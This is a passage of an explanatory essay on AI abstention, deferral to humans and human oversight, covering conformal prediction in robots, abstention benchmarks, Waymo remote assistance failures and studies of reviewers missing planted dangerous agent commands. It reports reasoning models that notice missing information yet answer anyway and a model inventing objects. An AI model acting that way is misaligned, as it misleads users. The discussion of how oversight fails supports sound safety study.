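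Weighting needs a good estimate of how common each kind of input is in the new place, which takes a sample of inputs but not their correct answers. It also assumes that the relation between input and correct answer hasn't changed, so it can handle covariate shift but not semantic shift. The calibration set must also contain some cases of the new kind. Here ten dark photos carry about half the total weight, which makes the threshold unreliable, and with no dark photos there would be nothing to reweight.

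Another repair adjusts the error setting α after each case. The system replaces α with α + γ(ε − e), where ε is the target error rate, e is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the size of the step. With a target of 10%, a miss lowers α by 0.9γ, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.1γ. The setting stops drifting when about one case in ten is a miss. This works even if the population keeps changing, but someone has to supply the right answer soon after each case, which in the Thai clinics would have meant a specialist reading every photo. It also controls only the long-run average error rate, so the system can still make a run of errors just after conditions change.

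Designers can instead assume a limit on how much the new population differs from the old one and pick a threshold that holds for the worst case within that limit. Nobody can check the limit in advance, and a generous limit makes the prediction sets so large that the robot asks for help almost every time. All these methods work best for changes that someone has anticipated or can measure, so they offer little protection against the first few cases of something new.

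### KnowNo: robots that ask for help

Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind first used conformal sets to make a robot ask for help, in a system called KnowNo. To their knowledge, nobody had applied conformal prediction to planning with language models before.

In KnowNo, the language model proposes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and its probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Probabilities for whole sentences would be hard to compare, since a longer sentence tends to get a lower probability whatever it means. If the conformal set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot shows the person the options in the set, and the person chooses one.

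Tasks with several steps violate exchangeability, because what the robot does now affects what it sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole tasks, scoring each one by the step where the model's confidence in the right action was lowest.

The test used a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85% correct plans. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a fixed level. It was tuned to reach the same rate of correct plans.

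| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Cases with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help clearly improved results, and KnowNo needed less of it, but two requests in every three cases is still a lot. In another test, where a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, KnowNo asked at least once in 92% of trials. It completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so KnowNo would probably ask fewer questions in an ordinary kitchen.

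The guarantee covers only the plan. A robot can still drop the bowl while carrying out a correct plan, so fewer tasks than plans succeeded. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text description given to the model lists the right objects. If the camera software misses the metal bowl, the description will contain no ambiguity for the model to detect. More importantly for unplanned situations, Ren and colleagues drew the calibration and test cases from the same source, so exchangeability held by design. The experiments don't show how well KnowNo works in a kitchen unlike the ones it was calibrated for. Labeling 400 new cases for multi-step tasks would take about four hours, which is feasible for a factory but a lot to expect of each household.

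Later work has extended the idea to robots that don't plan in words. *SAFE* (2025) detects failures in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) generates requests for help in these models. *ENCP* (2026) adapts conformal prediction to robots that navigate by verbal directions.

Without such additions, robot planners usually fail to abstain when they should. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on photos of real scenes paired with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as a request to hand over a rubber duck that isn't there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of them, and Google's specialised robotics model on 16.5%. When an instruction could refer to more than one object, as in KnowNo's microwave example, the six models abstained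 only 2.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 usually picked one of the candidates, and in 430 cases it made up an object.

A prompt that explicitly allowed abstention and included examples raised the robotics model's abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000 tasks. But every instruction in the test called for abstention, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The result therefore doesn't show how often the prompt would make the model refuse instructions it should follow.

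### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

Chatbots also get questions that can't be answered as asked. For example, someone writes that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack information, and others have a false premise, no known answer or an answer that has changed since the model's training. The benchmark counts "I don't know" as abstention, along with asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false premise.

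The 20 models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, did well on questions with no known answer and poorly on most others. They seldom declined a question they should have answered. Model size hardly mattered. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, abstained about equally well with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining, or declining to answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers usually train it by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. In their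 reasoning, the models often wrote that something was missing, then filled in a value and answered anyway.

Newer studies mostly agree. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that leading models abstained on 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. The models could recognise that information was missing and still give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from evidence inside the models.

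*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with 83 human participants. The participants spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones and were better than every reasoning model at judging when to abstain. The models tended to write more on the unanswerable questions, although they had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

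This suggests that the models often have the relevant information but answer anyway by default. Instructions can change this. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a prompt describing when to abstain helped and caused few wrongful refusals. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which used questions about images, raised correct abstention from 1% to 41% with a very strong instruction. Having several models check one another also helped, but made them worse at the questions that did have answers.

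Recognizing an unanswerable question is also easier than recognizing an unfamiliar situation. A reader can see from the text that the dog's weight is missing, but no one can tell from looking at a rare road sign that the training data contained too few of them.

Training can also change the default. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded small reasoning models for stopping once they had established that information was missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened reasoning by 44%. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single training example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. The behaviour therefore takes little training data to fix, but it may be just as easy to disturb by accident.

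In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the reward so that a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns c (between 0 and 1) and a wrong answer earns 0. With c = 0.8, a model should attempt a problem only if it has at least an 80% chance of success. Setting c = 0 gives the usual scoring, which favours guessing.

In practice, standard training with this reward was unreliable. In a maze with an easy exit worth 0.4, the model soon took the exit every time and stopped trying to reach the goal. When a model rarely tries anything else, the training signal that could correct it shrinks towards zero. Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with (1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)). The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training still pushes the model to solve the problem even when it nearly always abstains.

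With small Qwen models on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. At this setting, the model declined nearly three quarters of the problems. It solved at most about 18% of all the problems, so roughly a third of the answers it gave were wrong, and a user would still have to check its answers.

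## When should a system ask a person for help, and what if nobody can answer?

A model that declines a question leaves the user to find an answer elsewhere. In deferral, the system passes the decision to a particular person, as Google's eye-screening team did when it had specialists review the photos its model had rejected. Deferral helps only if that person is available and likely to do better than the system, and a change in conditions can affect both.

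### The deferral rule

A system should ask for help when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the loss caused by asking plus the expected loss from the person's errors. If a wrong decision causes a loss L, the system errs with probability p, the person errs with probability q, and asking causes a loss c, then the system should ask when pL > c + qL.

Suppose a wrong decision causes a loss of 1,000 and asking a person causes a loss of 10. The system errs 5% of the time, and the person errs 2% of the time. Acting alone has an expected loss of 50, and asking has an expected loss of 10 + 20 = 30, so the system should ask. If a wrong decision caused a loss of only 100, the expected loss would be 5 for acting alone and 12 for asking, so the same system with the same confidence should act alone.

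The better choice also changes if the situation is unfamiliar to the person. With a human error rate of 6%, asking has an expected loss of 70, which is worse than acting alone. In this example, the two options break even at a human error rate of 4%. A shift often makes both the system and the person less accurate, so the choice depends on whose accuracy falls faster. If the system's error rate rises to 20% while the person's rises to 6%, asking is better, with an expected loss of 70 compared with 200 for acting alone.

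The system can also choose wrongly if it underestimates its own error rate. If it estimates 2% when the true rate is 5%, it compares an expected loss of 20 with 30 for asking and goes ahead, although the true expected loss is 50. Any estimate below 3% leads to the same mistake. The person never hears about the case, so nobody corrects the estimate. Conformal prediction, which KnowNo uses to decide when a robot should ask, has a similar weakness because its guarantee no longer holds when the population changes.

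A designer who distrusts the estimate can build in a margin. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) derives one for choosing between two treatments when the outcomes may have shifted since researchers collected the data. The designer still has to guess α, the largest shift to allow for. In the worst case, the shift reduces the value of committing to a treatment by α, but it reduces the value of abstaining and picking one at random by only α/2. Adding a bonus of α/2 for abstaining therefore gives the best policy for the worst case.

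### Learning to defer

A system that asks for help whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold sends a person the cases where the model is least confident, even if the person is more likely than the model to get them wrong. Learning to defer accounts for the person's accuracy by training the system on cases for which developers have both the correct answer and a person's answer.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea to work by Chow in 1957 on classifiers that can decline a case. Madras and colleagues modelled what happens after the classifier declines in 2018, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag found the first practical training loss whose minimum also gives the best classifier and deferral rule. They add an extra output, "defer", to the classifier's ordinary classes. Software turns the scores of all the outputs into shares that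 add up to 1, and the loss for each training case is

−log(share of the correct class) − h × log(share of "defer"),

where h is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 if not. Training therefore raises the "defer" score only on the kinds of case that the person handles well. In use, the system defers when "defer" scores at least as high as every class. Ideally, that happens when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as that of the model's best answer, which is the deferral rule with a cost of asking of zero.

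This assumes that the person is always equally reliable, but people get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared) was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They built a system that also accounts for the time and the person's recent record, and tested it with simulated people whose accuracy changed over a session.

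On a photo-labelling task, the method raised the combined accuracy of person and machine from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator who gained most, and by one to two percentage points for two others. On chest X-rays, it raised a ranking score (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.79 to 0.84, although Mou and colleagues exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make differences between the methods easier to see.

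Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers reduced the gain on the photos by at most 0.36 points, so most of that gain came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from that pattern. However, the system gets this feedback only from the cases it defers to the person. If it stops deferring to somebody who is tired, it may not detect that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

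They also assume that the cases stay the same while the person changes. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested deferral methods when the cases change. They trained models to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, using a set of about 101,000 retinal photos, then added blur or noise to the test photos. They compared two learned deferral methods with five that defer when a measure of uncertainty passes a threshold.

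On noisy photos, one of the learned methods consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly and kept the ones it got wrong. Even on clean photos, it had learned to defer mostly patients with glaucoma, whether or not it could recognize the disease. The best uncertainty method sampled ten slightly different versions of the model and measured how much they disagreed. It stayed reliable on both blurred and noisy photos, but another uncertainty method did badly even on clean ones.

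Wundram and Baumgartner also tried the models on real photos from a camera not used for the training set. None of the models classified these photos well enough for a test of deferral to be meaningful. A clinic with that camera would need enough people to read every photo.

Agents that take many actions in a row have the same difficulty. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained agents alone in simulated games and robot tasks, then tested them on altered versions in which they could hand control to an expert but were penalized for it. They compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments. None was consistently best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal policy trained with access to the expert and the test conditions.

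Danesh and colleagues found a useful way to rehearse before deployment. They let a half-trained agent play the novice and the fully trained agent play the expert, which helped them pick better policies. A system can also keep learning after deployment. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes one that learned to send corrupted images to whichever of three people was best at that kind of image.

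These experiments mostly treat the person as available whenever the system asks. In practice, a few people often serve many systems.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis that nobody watches continuously. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of remote assistants, who might tell it whether a vehicle ahead has its signals on or suggest a path around an obstacle. They don't steer or brake, and the car can reject their advice. Waymo said in February 2026 that answers took seconds on average and that the car usually resolved its question before the answer arrived.

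Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. The fleet had grown to 4,488 by November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, so the number of assistants may have changed too.

### The San Francisco blackout

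On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car asked a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed, then waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these confirmations during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution".

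Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them in the first hours. At about 3 PM, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

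The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area during those eleven hours. The commission's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says it can't be certain that every stop required it. Some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams or erratic drivers. In more than 96% of all the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or first responders retrieved the remaining cars manually, including some parked out of the way.

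These are stops, not vehicles, and some accounts confuse the two. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which is impossible if only 829 were in the area. The average was about two stops per car, although some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all.

The high share of stops that ended without retrieval is also a poor measure of the harm. A car that blocked an ambulance for half an hour and then drove away would count towards the 96%. According to SFCTA's account of a public hearing in March 2026, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to respond, taking almost an hour in one case. Waymo apologized for the disruption but declined to tell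 the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it has per assistant.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. That seems right in hindsight, but at noon the company had no obvious reason to stop a service that was coping.

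### Why all the cars asked at once

On an ordinary day, cars need help for mostly unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked truck in one district and a confusing set of traffic cones in another. Because these events are independent, busy and quiet moments largely even out across a large fleet, and a small team can serve it. In a blackout, the requests are no longer independent, because hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at the same time.

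A small example shows how much this matters. All of its numbers are invented:

- 800 cars share 10 assistants.
- Each answer takes an average of 30 seconds, so the team can give 20 answers a minute.
- A car that asks stands still until it gets its answer.
- On a normal day, each car asks once every two hours of driving. In the blackout, it asks once every ten minutes of driving.

On the normal day, the assistants get 6.7 requests a minute. By chance alone, they would get more than 20 in one minute about once every three months. Call centres plan for such loads with the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability P that a caller has to wait:

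P = B / (Σ Aˡ/l! + B), where B = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A).

N is the number of assistants, A is the average number of them the requests would keep busy, and the sum runs from l = 0 to N − 1. Here N is 10 and A is 3.3, so about one request in 400 has to wait.

In the blackout, 800 moving cars would send 80 requests a minute, enough to keep 40 assistants busy. The formula doesn't work when A is larger than N, because it assumes an endless supply of callers, so the queue would grow forever. In a fleet, a waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue grows only until few enough cars are moving for the assistants to keep up. That happens at 200 moving cars, which send 20 requests a minute, the most the assistants can answer. The other 600 cars are stopped, each for an average of 600/20 = 30 minutes. About 380 cars are already stopped after the first ten minutes.

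| Situation | Requests per minute if all cars move | Cars stopped | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day, 10 assistants | 6.7 | 3 | 30 seconds |
| Blackout, 10 assistants | 80 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| Blackout, 20 assistants | 80 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| Blackout, 10 assistants, cars ask a fifth as often | 16 | 9 | 35 seconds |

Doubling the staff still leaves half the fleet stopped, but having each car request help less often nearly eliminates the queue. Reducing the fleet to fewer than 200 cars also works, because they could not send more than 20 requests a minute.

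The example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate the scale of what happened in San Francisco. Waymo's real request rates are secret, its assistants also serve other cities, and many cars resolve their own questions while they wait. But stopped cars can also make things worse by blocking one another, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout and described in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Clearing such a jam may require answering certain cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

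### A cost of asking that depends on the queue

Under the deferral rule, a longer queue makes asking less worthwhile. In the first example, asking was better than acting alone by 20. If each minute of waiting reduces that advantage by 2, asking becomes the worse choice when the wait exceeds ten minutes. A car with a fixed threshold doesn't account for the wait, so it keeps asking.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies the same problem on social media, where software decides which posts to send to human reviewers. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023. Platforms typically remove posts above one harmfulness score, keep posts below another, and send those in between for review. Because these thresholds are fixed, reviewers are overloaded when many borderline posts arrive together and idle in quiet periods, when they could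 be catching other mistakes.

Lykouris and Weng's alternative sends a post for review only if the expected loss from relying on the software exceeds the delay that one more post would cause. It estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this method worked much better than rules that ignored the queue. A moderation system can let the software decide, but a robotaxi has to do something safe while it waits for help.

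Waymo's two main fixes fit this reasoning. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo has also begun triaging operational problems. Zoox, a competitor, monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

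Asking for help less often is also risky, because the car must then be right more often. During the blackout, police directed traffic at some intersections, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would be a mistake. A region marked as blacked out is likely to contain many such intersections. Rivers reports that Waymo recalled its entire fleet in November 2026, partly because its cars did not always stay stopped when police signalled them to.

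Hiring enough remote operators for the worst case is probably unrealistic. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) cites an estimate, based on the Erlang C formula, that 19,072 operators could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes that each car needs five minutes of help every 397 hours, a rate taken from Waymo's 2018 test data. But about 147,000 cars are on the road in Boston at any moment, far more than those operators could handle if every car needed help at once.

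More elaborate models can allow for bursts of requests. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) calculate staffing for a centre where each car's request creates a batch of tasks, because several operators judge different versions of what might happen next. They conclude that remote support needs far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. But in their analysis, the number of operators grows in proportion to batch size, and in a blackout the batch could include most of a fleet.

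### When the person gives the wrong answer

A prompt answer can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car set off again.

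The car was doing the right thing when it asked for help, and the assistant's answer led it to make a mistake. But Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses in Austin on other occasions, and the company had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. The incident therefore doesn't show that the car would have done better without help.

Waymo and its competitors say their cars can reject bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. The protection probably works better for some kinds of advice than for others. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors detect the cyclist and the car can wait. But the car asks whether a bus has its signals on because its own reading is uncertain, so it has little basis for overruling the answer.

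A designer could require two assistants to agree before a car passes something that might be a school bus. If each is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.04% of the time. With the earlier numbers, the expected loss falls from 30 to about 20, even though the loss from asking doubles. However, two people looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake. The rule would also double the number of answers needed, a particular problem during a blackout, so it makes sense only for rare and dangerous questions.

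### What the companies disclose

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help. In its reply, Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure, because the car resolves most of them before anyone answers, and that a competitor could learn from the detailed figures. Waymo says it uses these figures, broken down by city and time of day, to decide how many assistants it needs.

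The companies were more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. They reported average one-way latencies of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo gave 150 milliseconds for its assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard setting a limit for remote assistance.

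Latency seems the smaller problem when the car does the driving. Waymo's overseas delay is a quarter of a second, compared with two minutes for a stop, and faster connections would not have shortened the queue in San Francisco. Markey also criticised Waymo for using overseas assistants without US driving licences, but the assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan. The request rates matter more. To judge whether a fleet could cope with an earthquake, a city needs to know how often the cars request help, how long an answer takes and how many people can answer. The companies could disclose these figures to regulators in confidence if publishing them would help competitors.

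### When stopping is itself a hazard

If nobody answers, a driverless car is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. On the SAE scale, a Level 4 system like Waymo's must be able to do this without human help. Parking at the kerb clearly counts. Smith says a car arguably belongs at Level 3, where the system still depends on a person to take over, if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. He has pushed for years to add a minimum standard to SAE's concept of a minimal risk condition, so that not every stop would count.

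The deferral rule covers only acting and asking, but a system can also stop, which has its own expected loss. For a car at the kerb, this loss may be close to zero. In the middle of an intersection it grows with every minute, and in front of a fire engine it may be greater than the loss from the mistake that stopping was meant to prevent. The car's response to uncertainty about a dark traffic signal therefore needs to account for where it will wait as well as whether to ask. The car could ask earlier, while it can still pull over, or turn off before the intersection.

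The trigger for the fallback matters too. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the assistants. In the blackout, the connection apparently still worked but the answers were late, so a fallback that starts only when the connection fails might not have started. Aurora (2026) has a broader requirement for its driverless trucks, which must stay safe whenever an assistant does not respond, whatever the reason, for instance by pulling off the freeway. A time limit on waiting would have the same effect for a robotaxi, although hundreds of cars trying to pull over in the same few streets would soon run out of places.

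Markey's office also questions the fallback's assumption that the car can get off the road without guidance. In a Santa Monica collision that the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo car hit a student, who had minor injuries, and stopped in the travel lane. An assistant called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Stopping at once was reasonable, but the car then needed a person to get it out of the lane. For faster roads, Waymo has a tool that lets a trained assistant move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

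A car also needs enough power left to reach a safe place. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. A remote assistant can't move a car with an empty battery, so the company has to send people to retrieve it, and they may have to get through the same traffic jam.

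Keeping cars away from a hazard is often easier than finding them a safe place to stop in the middle of it. When a storm flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area on November 18, 2026, Waymo had tracked the forecast and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 AM, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The company responded more cautiously than in the blackout, when it suspended service almost an hour after requests surged. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down on a different street.

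## Do people catch the errors they are asked to catch?

When a Waymo car sends a remote assistant a question about a school bus, the assistant at least knows there is a decision to make. A person monitoring a system for silent failures has to notice the problem without being prompted, usually after a long run of outputs that were fine.

### Losing practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why monitoring an automated system for errors is so hard. It mainly discusses industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers had automated what they knew how to automate and left the rest to the operators. Operators usually have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which demands more skill than normal running. But skills fade without practice, and automation had removed the routine work that provided it.

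Bainbridge worried that plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never learn to. A more reliable system makes the problem worse because it gives operators less practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed automatic controls because they make better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for checking those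 decisions.

Her paper argues from other people's experiments, mostly about physical processes. There is now some direct evidence of deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on automation, among people who use AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

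Bainbridge's worry about the next generation has some support too. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomized trial with 52 developers, found that AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test. Developers who used the AI for explanations, rather than simply delegating the work to it, were an exception. But they chose to work that way, so they may already have been keener to learn.

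### Bias, lost awareness and fatigue

One reason a skilled person can still miss an error is automation bias, in which the person looks at the output but gives it too much weight. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. The group is small, but the result suggests that expertise does not reliably protect against the bias.

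People may not notice an AI's influence on their own judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), 50 specialists analyzed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. One decision was whether to measure a farm's yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). The specialists went with the agent's preference 86% of the time. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

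Neither option was wrong, so the trial measured deference rather than missed errors. Following a reasonable suggestion may be sensible when the evidence is balanced, but it means an organisation can't find out how independent its reviewers are just by asking them.

Loss of situation awareness is a different problem, because the person may be willing to distrust the system but not know what is going on. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such time and must act on very little information. In the Key Largo crash, McGee was looking at the floor when Autopilot switched itself off. Even if he had been very sceptical of Autopilot, he would not have known where the parked SUV was.

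In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these prompts, and described how people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

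A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they are capable of saying no. But people can reject a plan because they don't want it, even if it is safe. Better evidence of fatigue is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

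### The planted command

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the study team replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.)

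Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command, while an automatic classifier blocked most of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue doesn't explain the whole result, because only 17% of testers caught the command even early on. If that rate had held throughout, about 179 testers would have caught it and 874 would still have missed it. Perhaps testers arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", or trusted the agent, or didn't understand what the command would do. The decline also comes from comparing different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. Those who got through 50 prompts may include more people who clicked quickly from the start.

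The study has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a folder was deleted, and they might be more careful with their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. The study estimates the average fairly precisely (sampling error is about two percentage points either way), but each person saw only one planted command, so it can't show whether the same person would catch the next one. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands.

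The main limit in applying this result to unplanned situations is that the danger was a familiar kind, which an experienced developer could have recognized by reading the command. With a new kind of failure, even a careful reader may not know what to look for, so 13.6% is probably optimistic for those cases.

People are much better at catching errors when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. In more than 40,000 runs, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that tried to access credentials or other things outside the task. The threat they missed most often was a command that appeared to run a routine analysis script. Players approved it 64.7% of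 the time, although the game's history log showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

The game was not a controlled study, and its players chose to take part. But about 34% of its commands were threats, compared with one per session in Anthropic's study, and that alone could account for much of the difference. Suppose a reviewer feels suspicious about 90% of dangerous commands and 5% of safe ones. In 1,000 commands from the game, 340 are dangerous, so the reviewer suspects 306 dangerous commands and 33 safe ones, and about nine in ten suspicions are correct. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer suspects about 50 safe commands for every dangerous one. A reviewer who investigates those 50 and finds nothing will reasonably start to ignore the feeling, even though they can still detect danger as well as they did in the game.

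The players' caution also interfered with routine work. They blocked 45% of attempts to delete a folder of build output, which developers often clear.

### Too much to read

Even an attentive reviewer may not have time to check everything. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the work week. Anthropic is an extreme case, but other firms that adopt agents this heavily will face the same shortage of time.

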